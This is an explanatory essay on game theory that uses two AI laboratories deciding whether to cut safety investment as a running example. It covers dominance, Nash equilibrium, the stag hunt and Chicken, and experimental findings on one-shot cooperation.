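# Dominant strategies and coordination when individual and joint payoffs diverge

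## The choice to cut safety investment as a game

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what several agents do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* credits John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern with its first general formulation, in 1944. A game consists of agents, the options open to each, and each agent's ranking of the outcomes their choices can jointly produce. It need not be playful or competitive.

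In some games, one option is best for each agent whatever the others do, yet everyone ends up worse off if everyone takes it. In other games, the best option depends on what the others do. Driving on the left, for example, is sensible if oncoming traffic does the same and dangerous if it doesn't, so a driver has to find out or guess what other people will do. Agents can face the same temptation in both kinds of game, so the two are easy to confuse.

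Two AI laboratories, A and B, are racing to build more capable systems. Each spends part of its budget on safety, such as testing models before release and delaying a launch when the tests go badly. Each must decide whether to keep that investment or cut it and put the money into speed, without knowing the other's decision. Suppose the outcomes rank as follows, with A's number first in each cell.

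| | B keeps | B cuts |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps** | 3, 3 | −1, 5 |
| **A cuts** | 5, −1 | 1, 1 |

If both laboratories keep their safety investment, each gets 3. If only one cuts, it pulls ahead and gets 5, while the other gets −1 because it has lost the race and still has to live with its rival's less carefully tested systems. If both cut, neither gains a lead, the systems are more dangerous, and each gets 1. Game theorists label the payoff for cutting alone T (temptation), for both keeping R (reward), for both cutting P (punishment), and for keeping alone S (sucker). Here T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = −1. These numbers are illustrative, and whether real laboratories face similar payoffs is an empirical question.

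### Reading the table

A payoff is a number that ranks an outcome by everything the agent cares about. For most purposes, only the order of the payoffs matters. Hausman (2015), in *Taking the Prisoner's Dilemma seriously*, points out that changing a top payoff to 12,468 and the lowest ones to −36 would leave the game the same. Their sizes also matter when an agent has to weigh outcomes by their probability.

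If laboratory B keeps its safety investment, laboratory A gets 3 by keeping its own and 5 by cutting, so cutting is A's best reply, the option with the highest payoff given what the other does. If B cuts, A gets −1 by keeping and 1 by cutting, so cutting is again the best reply. An option is strictly dominant if it gives its agent a higher payoff than every alternative, whatever the others do. Cutting is therefore strictly dominant for A and, because the table is symmetric, for B as well.

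One option weakly dominates another if it is never worse and is better in at least one case. Suppose a laboratory that keeps its safety investment while its rival cuts got 1 rather than −1, perhaps because some customers reward its caution. A would then do equally well by keeping or cutting if its rival cut, but would still do better by cutting if its rival kept. Cutting would still weakly dominate keeping, but would no longer strictly dominate it.

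A Nash equilibrium is a combination of options in which no agent can gain by changing its own option alone. When both laboratories keep their safety investment, either could raise its payoff from 3 to 5 by cutting, so this is not an equilibrium. Nor is it an equilibrium when only one keeps its investment, because that laboratory could raise its payoff from −1 to 1 by cutting. When both cut, a laboratory that switched to keeping would drop from 1 to −1, so mutual cutting is the only equilibrium in the table.

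Ties between payoffs can add equilibria. When a laboratory that keeps its safety investment while the other cuts gets 1, the same as if both cut, the two outcomes in which only one laboratory cuts are equilibria too. The laboratory that keeps would still get 1 by cutting, and the one that cuts would fall from 5 to 3 by keeping. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) is therefore mistaken in giving mutual cutting as the only equilibrium even when the dominance is merely weak.

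A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one agent better off and none worse off. In the original table, moving from both laboratories cutting to both keeping is a Pareto improvement, since each laboratory's payoff rises from 1 to 3. No other cell allows one. A laboratory that has cut alone already has its best payoff and would lose by any change, and every move away from mutual keeping hurts at least one laboratory. Both laboratories would therefore gain by moving together from mutual cutting, the only outcome that neither would leave on its own.

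If the sizes of the payoffs are meaningful, cutting safety investment adds 2 to a laboratory's own payoff whatever its rival does (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of −1) and takes 4 from its rival's. When both cut, each therefore gains 2 and loses 4, ending at 1 instead of 3. If they took turns cutting, each would alternate between 5 and −1 and average 2, which is less than the 3 each gets when neither cuts.

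### Where the Prisoner's Dilemma came from

Any game with T above R above P above S is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, researchers at the RAND Corporation, devised one in January 1950 as a hard test of the idea that people end up at Nash equilibria. *On the Early History of Experimental Economics* (Roth, 1993) describes the experiment, in which two players played the same game a hundred times for pennies. Their stakes differed, as those of real laboratories do, but the game was still a Prisoner's Dilemma because each player's own payoffs fell in the right order. Equilibrium play throughout would have earned one player nothing and the other 50 cents, while unbroken cooperation would have earned them 50 cents and a dollar. They actually earned 40 cents and 65 cents.

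Flood and Dresher took this as evidence against equilibrium play. In comments printed in their report, Nash objected that a hundred rounds between the same two people are one long game, in which each can respond to the other's earlier moves. The objection is a good one, so we can learn little from the experiment about a choice that two agents make only once.

The game got its story about prisoners a few months later, when the mathematician Albert Tucker, who had supervised Nash's doctorate, wrote a handout to explain it to psychologists at Stanford. Rasmusen (2005) dates the handout to May 1950. In a common version of the story, the police hold two robbers and offer each the same deal. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other gets ten years. If both confess, they get five years each, and if neither does, they get two years each for stealing the getaway car. Each robber shortens his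 own sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but if both confess, each serves three years more than if both had stayed silent. Tucker titled the handout "A Two-Person Dilemma". People often credit him with the name "prisoner's dilemma" as well, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that name first appeared in print in a 1957 book by Luce and Raiffa.

### Reordering the payoffs

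The Prisoner's Dilemma has drawn more attention than any other game, though Guerra-Pujol (2013), in *The Parable of the Prisoners*, counts it as one of 78 possible two-person games. That figure covers games in which each player has two options and no ties in ranking the outcomes. Twelve of them are symmetric, and several of those could describe a laboratory tempted to cut safety investment.

Three variants of the running example matter most here, and each comes from swapping two payoffs that are adjacent in the ranking. Bruns (2018) uses such swaps to show how a change in circumstances can turn one social dilemma into another, or into a game with no conflict.

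Exchange T and R, so that both keeping pays 5 and cutting alone pays only 3, and the result is a stag hunt.

| Stag hunt | B keeps | B cuts |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps** | 5, 5 | −1, 3 |
| **A cuts** | 3, −1 | 1, 1 |

A laboratory with these payoffs would rather belong to a safe industry than get ahead by cutting safety investment. Neither option dominates, because each laboratory does best by matching the other's choice. Both keeping and both cutting are therefore equilibria, and both laboratories prefer the first. The name "stag hunt" comes from an image used by Jean-Jacques Rousseau, which *Evolutionary Markovian Strategies in 2 x 2 Spatial Games* retells. Two hunters can catch a stag together or a rabbit each on their own, and a hunter who goes after the stag alone will probably go hungry.

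Exchange P and S instead, and the result is Chicken.

| Chicken | B keeps | B cuts |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps** | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| **A cuts** | 5, 1 | −1, −1 |

Mutual cutting is now the worst outcome for both laboratories, perhaps because it ends in an accident so bad that each would rather maintain its safety investment alone and lose the race. Again neither option dominates, but this time each laboratory's best reply is the opposite of what the other does. Setting aside randomised choices, the equilibria are the two outcomes in which exactly one laboratory cuts, and each would prefer to be the one that does. This game is called Chicken. W. W. Norton's *A Primer on Game Theory* traces the name to teenagers of the 1950s who drove at each other down the middle of the road. The first to swerve lost face, and both risked death if neither did. The game is also called Snowdrift or Hawks and Doves,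 as *Cognitive hierarchy theory and two-person games* (2016) notes.

The remaining swap, of R and P, produces Deadlock.

| Deadlock | B keeps | B cuts |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps** | 1, 1 | −1, 5 |
| **A cuts** | 5, −1 | 3, 3 |

In Deadlock, cutting safety investment strictly dominates, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but both laboratories prefer mutual cutting to mutual keeping, so there is no dilemma, at least for them. They might have these preferences if the safety programme were expensive and never caught a fault. *Cognitive biases shape the evolution of zero-sum norms* (2025) classes Deadlock as a game in which the dominant option also leads to the socially preferred outcome.

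Dominance depends on only two comparisons, T against R and P against S. If T is above R and P is above S, cutting dominates. If both comparisons go the other way, keeping dominates, and theorists call the game Harmony. If only one comparison favors cutting, neither option dominates, and a laboratory needs some view about what its rival will do. When cutting dominates, whether the pair would do better if both kept depends on R and P. A small mistake about the payoffs can have large effects. A laboratory that overrates the payoff from cutting alone, just enough to put T above R, will mistake a stag hunt for a Prisoner's Dilemma. It will then cut even against a rival that was going to keep, and both will be worse off.

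### What a payoff stands for

Lehtinen (2011), in *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory*, separates building the payoff table from analysing it. Everything that moves the agents, including greed, loyalty, guilt and concern for the public, goes into the numbers when the table is built, and no new motive may be added during the analysis. This distinction helps answer people new to the Prisoner's Dilemma, who often reasonably object that they care about the other prisoner. If a laboratory's payoff of 5 for cutting alone already includes its concern for everyone the cut would harm, then raising that concern again does not answer the argument for cutting. If the payoff leaves that concern out, the table is wrong and should be rewritten.

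The better table depends on the kind of caring involved. Suppose the original numbers measured only profit. A cut raises a laboratory's profit by 2 and lowers its rival's by 4, so a laboratory that gave its rival's profit more than half the weight of its own would prefer to keep its safety team whatever the rival did, making keeping its dominant strategy. Another laboratory might feel no general goodwill toward its rival but feel guilty about taking advantage of one that had kept its safety team. If that guilt takes 3 off the payoff for cutting alone, T falls to 2, below R at 3, and the other payoffs don't change. If the rival has the same scruple, the two are in a stag hunt, and what each should do depends on what the other will do.

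Agents who care a great deal about others can still be in a Prisoner's Dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on game theory describes two saints who want nothing for themselves. One wants to feed the children of Calcutta and the other the children of Bogotá. An aid agency will give the most if both nominate the same city, less if each nominates the other's city, and least if each nominates her own. Each saint gets more for her own children by nominating her own city, whatever the other does, but when both do so, both groups of children get less than they could have had. Two laboratories could be in the same position if each sincerely believed that the world would be safer with itself in the lead.

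The economist Ken Binmore has defended a more radical view, on which payoffs just record choices. Giving cutting a higher payoff then means that the agent would cut, so a laboratory that keeps its safety investment was never in a Prisoner's Dilemma. If that were right, it would make no sense to ask what an agent in a Prisoner's Dilemma should do. Hausman and Lehtinen both reject the view, and the running example illustrates one reason. Laboratory A prefers that B keep, because A gets 3 or 5 if B keeps and −1 or 1 if B cuts. But A doesn't make B's decision, so nothing A does in the game could reveal this preference. Hausman instead treats payoffs as "total subjective comparative evaluations", states of mind that help to explain choices. Lehtinen still expects rational players to cut, because he finds the argument from dominance compelling. This seems better than making cutting true by definition,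 because people can examine and dispute an argument's premises.

If the payoffs count only money, the game shows only that cutting safety investment earns a laboratory more whatever its rival does. A laboratory that also wants to avoid a catastrophe, or to do right by the people who use its products, may still have most reason to keep investing in safety. In a two-player game, the public's interests count only to the extent that one of the players cares about them, so even an outcome that both laboratories like best can be bad.

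Once it is clear what the numbers mean, two questions remain. The first is which kind of reasoning fits which table. A laboratory apparently needs to forecast its rival's choice only if it has no dominant option. The second is whether a laboratory tempted to cut has a determinate right action, one that follows from a theory of rational or moral choice without any information about what the rival will do. In the running example, cutting appears to be that action if rational choice is the standard. A morality that ranks outcomes by the good of everyone would put different numbers in the table, and cutting might not dominate there.

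## The argument from dominance

In the original table, laboratory A can conclude that it should cut its safety investment without any forecast of what laboratory B will do. The reasoning has four premises:

1. B will either keep its safety investment or cut it.
2. If B keeps, A gets 5 by cutting and 3 by keeping.
3. If B cuts, A gets 1 by cutting and −1 by keeping.
4. A's choice has no effect on whether B keeps or cuts.

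So A should cut. Collins (2022), in *The Prisoner's Dilemma Paradox*, calls the rule behind this conclusion the dominance principle: if one option turns out at least as well as every alternative whatever happens, it is the rational one to choose.

People reason this way outside games too. *A Unified Theory of Human Judgements and Decision-Making under Uncertainty* quotes the statistician Leonard Savage's story about a businessman considering buying a property just before a presidential election. He would buy if he knew the Democrat would win, and also if he knew the Republican would, so he decides to buy without waiting for the result. Savage called this the sure-thing principle. It is safe here partly because buying the property doesn't affect who wins.

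### Why A needs no forecast

Let p be the probability that B keeps its safety investment. If A cuts its own, its expected payoff is 5p + 1(1 − p) = 4p + 1. If A keeps it, its expected payoff is 3p − 1(1 − p) = 4p − 1. Cutting is therefore better for A by 2, whatever p is. If A is 90% sure that B will keep, it can expect 4.6 from cutting and 2.6 from keeping. If A is 90% sure that B will cut, it can expect 1.4 from cutting and −0.6 from keeping.

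The gain is constant only because of the numbers in this example. In general it is p(T − R) + (1 − p)(P − S), a weighted average of two positive amounts, so in any Prisoner's Dilemma the gain is positive for every p. A's forecast affects how well A expects to do, but not what it should do. Knowing B's plans would therefore be worthless to A for this decision, though A would pay a good deal to persuade B to cooperate.

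As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the argument from dominance only requires each player to know its own payoffs. It doesn't need the usual assumption in game theory that every player is rational, that every player knows this, and so on. A's best option is the same whether B is shrewd, confused or tossing a coin.

### When one choice affects the other

The fourth premise, that A's choice has no effect on B's, is easy to overlook. Without it, the same reasoning can lead to absurd conclusions. Suppose a laboratory is deciding whether to test a model before release. Testing costs 1, and the payoffs are as follows.

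| | Model fails after release | Model works |
|---|---|---|
| **Test** | −6 | 4 |
| **Don't test** | −5 | 5 |

The model will either fail or work, and in both cases the laboratory is better off by 1 if it hasn't paid for tests. By this reasoning it should never test anything. But engineers can fix the faults that tests find. If testing lowers the chance of failure from 50% to 10%, the laboratory's expected payoff is 3 with tests and 0 without them.

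A rival that watches and responds creates the same problem. Suppose B waits to see what A does and then copies it. A will get 3 if it keeps its safety investment and 1 if it cuts it, so it should keep it. Listing B's possible plans instead of its acts fixes the table, since A's choice doesn't affect which plan B has. A then has the following payoffs.

| | B keeps regardless | B cuts regardless | B copies A | B does the opposite |
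|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A keeps** | 3 | −1 | 3 | −1 |
| **A cuts** | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

Cutting is worse than keeping if B copies A, so it no longer dominates, and A needs to know something about B after all.

In the running example, A's influence on B has to be strong to make keeping the better choice. Let a be the probability that B keeps if A keeps, and b the probability that B keeps if A cuts. A's expected payoff is 4a − 1 from keeping and 4b + 1 from cutting, so keeping is better only if a exceeds b by more than a half. If A's example would raise the chance that B keeps from 30% to 60%, A should still cut.

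Letting B see A's choice doesn't by itself help A either. If B has the payoffs in the original table and chooses once, after seeing what A did, B still does best by cutting. Copying a laboratory that has kept its safety investment would lower B's payoff by 2. B might accept that if the two were going to meet again. Collins mentions a petrol station that lowers its price and finds its competitor matching it, and a country that pollutes and then faces sanctions. In these cases an act today affects what others do later, so the argument about a single choice doesn't carry over.

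The premise concerns only causal influence. Two laboratories that think alike may tend to make the same choice even though neither affects the other, and philosophers disagree about whether that gives either one a reason to keep.

### Weak dominance and repeated elimination

If keeping alone pays 1 instead of −1, cutting only weakly dominates. A's expected gain from cutting is then 2p, which is positive unless A is certain that B will cut. So A does need a belief about B, but only that B might keep.

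Sometimes an agent can work out what to do only by first ruling out some of the other agent's options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a three-option game of this kind. In the running example, suppose each laboratory can also withdraw from the race, for a payoff of −1 whatever its rival does. If its rival withdraws, a laboratory will win anyway, and it does better to win with its safety investment intact.

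| | B keeps | B cuts | B withdraws |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A keeps** | 3, 3 | −1, 5 | 5, −1 |
| **A cuts** | 5, −1 | 1, 1 | 3, −1 |
| **A withdraws** | −1, 5 | −1, 3 | −1, −1 |

Cutting isn't dominant for A, because keeping is better if B withdraws. But B has no reason to withdraw, since cutting gives B a higher payoff whatever A does. If A knows B's payoffs and believes that B is rational, it can cross out the last column. Cutting gives A a higher payoff in both remaining columns, so A should cut. Game theorists call this the iterated, or repeated, elimination of strictly dominated options.

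Here A relies on a belief about B's rationality, which it didn't need when there were only two options. A doesn't have to be certain of this belief, though. Cutting gains A 2 if B keeps or cuts and loses it 2 if B withdraws, so A should cut as long as it thinks B is more likely to keep or cut than to withdraw.

Even with two options, one of the laboratories may need such a belief. Suppose A has the original payoffs, but B has the stag hunt payoffs, so that B gets 5 if both keep their safety investment and only 3 if it cuts alone. If A keeps, B would rather keep too than cut and get ahead. But if B knows A's payoffs and that A is rational, it can predict that A will cut, in which case B does better by cutting too. Each then gets 1, although A would have got 3 and B 5 if both had kept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a "common knowledge" Prisoner's Dilemma.

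The order of elimination can affect the result when dominance is weak, but never when it is strict. In the variant where keeping while the rival cuts yields 1, eliminating keeping for both laboratories at once leaves only mutual cutting. If keeping is eliminated for A first, B gets 1 whether it keeps or cuts, so nothing else can be eliminated.

Longer chains of elimination require A to believe that B believes that A is rational, and so on. In 1984 Douglas Bernheim and David Pearce independently worked out what players could do if their rationality were common knowledge. An option is rationalizable if it is a best reply to some belief about what the others will do, and that belief gives weight only to options that are themselves best replies to beliefs of the same kind.

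Cutting is the only rationalizable option in the game with withdrawal. Withdrawing is never a best reply, so no rational laboratory would withdraw. Keeping is a best reply only for a laboratory that thinks its rival is at least as likely to withdraw as not, so a laboratory that expects its rival to be rational would not keep. Cutting is a best reply to cutting, so A can expect B to cut because B expects A to cut, and so on indefinitely.

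In two-player games, repeatedly eliminating dominated options leaves exactly the rationalizable ones, as long as one also eliminates any option that a random mixture of others beats. For example, suppose one option gives a payoff of 3 in one case and 0 in the other, a second gives 0 and 3, and a third gives 1 in both. Neither of the first two dominates the third, but choosing between them by coin toss gives an average of 1.5 in both cases, so the third is never a best reply.

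In the stag hunt, dominance eliminates neither option. A can keep because it expects B to keep, because B expects A to keep, and so on, and an equally good chain of expectations supports cutting. Neither laboratory can work out what to do just from knowing that the other is perfectly rational.

### Why two that cut do worse than two that keep

People often object that the dominance argument must be wrong because two laboratories that follow it get 1 each, while two that ignore it get 3 each. Collins takes this objection seriously. Folding a risky poker hand can be rational even if the next card would have won the game, but that loss is bad luck, whereas two prisoners who both confess can foresee their longer sentences.

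The figures are right, but they compare pairs of agents. Both laboratories must change their choices to move from 1 each to 3 each, and neither can choose for both. To judge A's reasoning, one has to hold B's choice fixed, and then A always does better by following the argument. Laboratories that ignore the argument get 3 only because their partners also don't cut, and either would have got 5 if it alone had cut.

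In a large industry where half the laboratories keep their safety investment, half cut it, and all are matched with competitors at random, those that cut would have an average payoff of 3 and those that keep their investment an average of 1. The laboratories that keep their investment would do better only if they mostly competed with each other. If a laboratory could make this happen by keeping its investment, perhaps because others can tell what kind of laboratory it is and respond, its choice would affect theirs and the fourth premise would be false.

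Collins also defends confessing, on the ground that neither prisoner can control what the other does, but suggests that the dilemma may be a counterexample to the idea that rational agents do what they expect will best satisfy their interests. This concedes too much, because each prisoner who confesses is doing what that idea describes. Neither could have shortened their own sentence by changing only their own choice.

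The complaint does apply to the two laboratories as a pair. A company that owned both and received the sum of their payoffs would order both to keep, and two independent laboratories have good reason to want an enforceable agreement. The philosopher Derek Parfit called a theory collectively self-defeating if everyone who follows it does worse by its own standards, but he denied that this refutes a theory about what is rational for one individual.

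### Cooperating only while the other's move is unknown

Experimenters usually use "cooperate" for the option that corresponds to keeping and "defect" for the one that corresponds to cutting. Many people cooperate in one-off games played for money. That alone is no objection to the dominance argument, since the players may care about more than money. A sharper test is whether people who would defect if they knew the other player's choice, whatever it was, also defect when they don't know it.

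The psychologists Shafir and Tversky (1992) ran this test in *Thinking through uncertainty*. According to *Balanced Quantum-Like Bayesian Networks*, each participant played a series of one-off Prisoner's Dilemmas, each against a different opponent. In some games, the experimenters told players that chance had put them in a "bonus group", which entitled them to learn the opponent's move before choosing. The cooperation rate was 3% when players learned that the opponent had defected, 16% when they learned that the opponent had cooperated, and 37% when they learned nothing.

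If people reasoned case by case, the cooperation rate without a report of the opponent's choice would lie between the rates for the two reports. Ordinary kindness can't explain why it was higher than both, because a player who cooperates out of kindness should also cooperate after learning that the opponent has done so. At most 19% of the choices made without a report (3% plus 16%) can have come from people who would cooperate after hearing at least one of the reports. So at least 18% (37% minus 19%) must have come from people who cooperated without a report but would defect after hearing either one.

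*Quantum-Like Bayesian Networks for Modeling Decision Making* (Moreira and Wichert, 2016) lists the results of this experiment alongside later ones by Croson, by Li and Taplin, by Busemeyer and colleagues, and by Hristova and Grinberg. The most recent test is in *Accounting the Role of Prosociality in the Disjunction Effect* (Xin, Liu and colleagues, 2026), where 72 students played 150 rounds without knowing that their opponents were fictitious.

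| Percentage who cooperated | Opponent known to defect | Opponent known to cooperate | Opponent's move unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shafir and Tversky | 3 | 16 | 37 |
| Croson | 33 | 68 | 70 |
| Li and Taplin | 18 | 23 | 28 |
| Busemeyer and colleagues | 9 | 16 | 34 |
| Hristova and Grinberg | 3 | 7 | 12 |
| Xin and colleagues | 20 | 30 | 36 |

In every row, people cooperated most when they didn't know the opponent's move, but the size of the effect varies a lot, and it almost vanishes in Croson's data. Li and Taplin's figures are averages over seven experiments. *Brainwave Phase Stability* lists seven experiments whose averages match theirs, and the effect appears in only four of them. The effect seems real, but it is probably smaller than it appeared in the original experiment.

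The table also gives a rough idea of how much a visible choice might influence the other player. Learning that the opponent had cooperated rather than defected raised cooperation by 13 percentage points in the original experiment and by 35 in Croson's. In the running example, A should keep only if doing so would raise B's probability of keeping by more than 50 points. The comparison is only suggestive, because the experiments used other payoffs and the players weren't laboratories.

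Shafir and Tversky thought that people facing uncertainty often fail to think through each branch of a decision. They also described quasi-magical thinking, which *Evolving useful delusions* (2014) explains as acting as if one's choice could affect an outcome that it can't, without believing that it can. A player may act as if cooperating could make the opponent cooperate, and stop doing so once they know the opponent's move. On either account, the players are making a mistake. But someone who takes their own choice as evidence of what similar people will choose might behave the same way without being confused about causes.

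Xin and colleagues used a statistical model of the students' choices and response times to try to separate a snap inclination to cooperate from a considered preference. The puzzling comparison is between not knowing the opponent's move and knowing that the opponent has cooperated. On average, the snap inclination was about the same in both conditions, but the considered preference for defecting was weaker when the move was unknown. This fits with people not fully working through the cases, though the model doesn't show why they don't.

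### How cooperation varies with the payoffs

In *Social surplus determines cooperation rates in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini (2016) had 348 people each choose once whether to cooperate or defect. Defecting alone paid $7, mutual defection $2 and cooperating alone $1. Mutual cooperation paid $3, $4, $5 or $6, depending on the group. Defecting therefore earned a player more in every group, whatever the other person did. The cooperation rate was 23% in the $3 group, 34% in the $4 group, 51% in the $5 group and 60% in the $6 group.

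The $4 game is closest to the running example because, in both, moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation raises the payoff by a third of the gap between the best and worst payoffs. About a third of people cooperated in the $4 game, though its payoffs measure only money.

The participants' expectations suggest that many of them treated the game more like a stag hunt, in which each player wants to match what the other does. After choosing, they guessed how many others had cooperated. Of those who guessed less than 10%, only 4% had cooperated themselves, while all twelve who guessed 90% or more had. People who cared only about their own earnings would have had no reason to base their choice on what they expected others to do. Some of the pattern may come from people assuming that others are like themselves, but a separate group who guessed without playing also expected more cooperation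 when it paid more.

Cooperators also do not seem to have simply overlooked the argument for defecting. Charness and colleagues found that participants with higher scores on the SAT, an American college admissions test, expected less cooperation from others but cooperated more once the analysis controlled for those expectations.

Raising the payment for mutual cooperation widens its advantage over mutual defection and shrinks the extra reward for exploiting a cooperator. Mengel (2018), in *Risk and Temptation*, tried to separate the incentives by pooling 96 studies with more than 3,500 participants. She found that cooperation in one-off games depended mainly on risk, meaning how much a cooperator loses if the other player defects. Temptation, the extra reward for defecting against a cooperator, mattered more in games with a fixed number of rounds. Mengel concluded that policymakers would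 do better to make cooperating less risky than to make defecting less tempting.

Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024) cast doubt on this in *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner’s Dilemma*. They reanalysed her 73 one-off games and found that seven weren't strict Prisoner's Dilemmas. In some, defecting was only weakly dominant, and two were games of Chicken. Leaving out all seven cut the estimated effect of risk by almost half. When they also left out games in which players would earn at least as much by taking turns to exploit each other, the effect was no longer distinguishable from zero, though with only 36 games left they could easily have missed a real effect.

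Gächter and colleagues then ran their own experiments with 1,993 participants. In the largest, 1,609 online workers each played one of eight games that varied risk, temptation and the gain from mutual cooperation independently. Between 47% and 64% cooperated, depending on the game. Neither risk nor temptation made a clear difference. Cooperation was about 8 percentage points higher in the games where mutual cooperation paid much more than mutual defection. Temptation did matter in a smaller experiment in which each person played all eight games, perhaps because participants could see it change from one game to the next.

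An effect of 8 points is modest, and some of the online workers may not have thought hard about the payoffs. Most expected the other player to choose whichever option the experimenters had labelled "A". But the gain from mutual cooperation was the only incentive that had a consistent effect in all the experiments. It is also the one incentive left out of the dominance argument, because no single player can choose between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. People who respond to that gain may care about what the other player earns, or they may be asking what the two of them should do together, and we can't tell which from their choices alone.

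## Reasoning when no option dominates

The dominance argument no longer applies if the other payoffs stay the same but the payoff for cutting alone falls from 5 to 2, as it did for the laboratory that would feel guilty about taking advantage of a careful rival.

| | B keeps | B cuts |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps** | 3, 3 | −1, 2 |
| **A cuts** | 2, −1 | 1, 1 |

This is a stag hunt, so A now needs a forecast of what B will do.

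Let p again be the probability that B keeps. A's expected payoff from keeping is still 4p − 1, but its expected payoff from cutting is now 2p + (1 − p) = p + 1. Keeping is better when 4p − 1 > p + 1, or p > 2/3. If A is 90% sure that B will keep, it can expect 2.6 from keeping and 1.9 from cutting. If it thinks the chances are even, it can expect 1 from keeping and 1.5 from cutting.

In any stag hunt the threshold is (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S)), where R − T is what A loses by cutting when B keeps, and P − S is what A loses by keeping when B cuts. In this table the losses are 1 and 2, so A needs odds of better than two to one that B will keep. If keeping alone paid 0 instead of −1, the threshold would fall to 1/2. If cutting alone paid 2.9, barely low enough for the table to remain a stag hunt, the threshold would be about 95%.

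B faces the same payoffs, so it will keep only if it is more than 2/3 sure that A will. To forecast B's choice, A has to estimate what B believes about A, which depends on what B thinks A believes about B, and so on. Suppose A is 80% sure that B would keep if it trusted A, and 80% sure that B does trust A. If these are independent, the chance that B keeps because it trusts A is 64%, which is below 2/3. Unless B might also keep without trusting A, A should cut, even if both laboratories would most like to keep together.

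### What equilibrium leaves open

Nash equilibrium is only a test of consistency, and both mutual keeping and mutual cutting pass it in the stag hunt. Telling A to play its part in an equilibrium doesn't help, because A keeps in one and cuts in the other. If A aims for mutual keeping while B aims for mutual cutting, A gets −1.

Game theorists have proposed many stricter tests. In *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results*, Crawford (1991) points out that most of them check only whether players would stick to an equilibrium they already expected. Both equilibria in the stag hunt pass easily, because a laboratory that deviated from either one on its own would do worse.

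The laboratories' choices would form an equilibrium if each laboratory were rational, knew its own payoffs and knew what the others would choose. Aumann and Brandenburger (1995) begin with this simple case in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*. The result follows almost directly from the definition of equilibrium, but it assumes knowledge that A lacks.

Their main result for two players assumes that each knows the other's beliefs, rather than the other's choice. If each player knows both sets of payoffs, knows that the other is rational, and knows what probabilities the other assigns to its options, then those probabilities form an equilibrium. ("Know" here means to assign probability 1.) For example, if A thinks B is 90% likely to keep, A will keep. B knows what A believes and that A is rational, so B is certain that A will keep, and B will keep too. But A can work this out, so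 A can't still think there is a 10% chance that B will cut. Only three pairs of beliefs are consistent with these assumptions: each laboratory is certain that the other will keep, each is certain that the other will cut, or each thinks the probability that the other will keep is exactly 2/3 and is indifferent between keeping and cutting.

With three or more players, two of them might hold different beliefs about a third. Aumann and Brandenburger therefore need two more assumptions. The first is that the players' beliefs are common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on. The second is that the players' probabilities differ only because their information differs.

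These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since players can land in an equilibrium by accident. They also give A no way to find out what B believes. Aumann and Brandenburger suggest that a car buyer might know a salesman's beliefs about her because she has seen the same statistics on how customers bargain. Two laboratories making a secret choice for the first time have no such statistics. Even if they knew each other's beliefs, they couldn't use the theorem to decide which of the three pairs to have. Aumann and Brandenburger say that their framework describes what players do and believe, and doesn't recommend anything.

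### Ways of choosing between equilibria

The obvious suggestion is that both laboratories should keep, because both prefer that outcome. In a 1988 book, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten called an equilibrium "payoff dominant" if it is better for every player than any other equilibrium, and they gave such an equilibrium priority in their theory of choosing between equilibria.

But A can choose only its own action, not an equilibrium. The gain from mutual keeping gives A a reason to keep only if B is likely enough to keep, and B faces the same problem. (Defenders of team reasoning make this point with an even simpler game, Hi-Lo, in which one way of matching is better for both players than the other.) The more A stands to lose by keeping alone, the more confident it must be that B will keep. If the payoff from keeping alone were −98 instead of −1, mutual keeping would still be best for both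 laboratories, but A would have to be more than 99% sure of B.

Harsanyi and Selten's other criterion, risk dominance, accounts for this danger. In a symmetric game with two options, the risk-dominant option is the best reply to a rival that is equally likely to choose either. In the stag hunt above, that option is cutting, which yields 1.5 on average against such a rival, while keeping yields 1. Harsanyi later decided to rely on risk dominance alone.

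But A should use any evidence it has about B, and if it has none, it isn't obvious that it should treat the chances as even. Risk dominance also leaves out most of what the laboratories stand to gain. If we add 100 to each laboratory's payoffs when the other keeps, making them 103 and 102, the threshold is still 2/3 and cutting is still risk dominant, even though mutual keeping now gives each laboratory 103 and mutual cutting gives each 1.

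Some support for risk dominance comes from models of large populations. In 1993 Kandori, Mailath and Rob, and separately Young, studied players who usually choose a best reply to what others have been doing but occasionally make mistakes. As mistakes become rarer, such populations spend almost all their time at the risk-dominant equilibrium. If players instead copy whoever is doing well, the population can settle at the payoff-dominant equilibrium. These are predictions about where a population will end up, so they help A only if B's population has had time to get there.

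The economist Thomas Schelling studied how people coordinate using information outside the payoffs. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he described asking people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if the two couldn't agree on a place or time beforehand. Most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Schelling called such answers focal points. Shared experience makes them stand out to both people, and each can expect the other to notice them.

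Names and labels can matter here even when the payoffs are the same. Crawford compares two drivers meeting head-on, who must both choose left or both choose right, with two drivers meeting at a crossroads, where one must go and the other must stop. In a traditional analysis, these are the same game with one player's options renamed. In practice, drivers meeting head-on can both follow the same rule, such as "keep left", but drivers at a crossroads need some way to tell their roles apart.

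More than one outcome may stand out to the laboratories. Mutual keeping stands out because it is best for both, and mutual cutting may stand out because other companies have recently cut. A focal point also helps A only if B notices the same one and expects A to act on it. A still has to forecast what B will do, though asking what stands out may improve that forecast.

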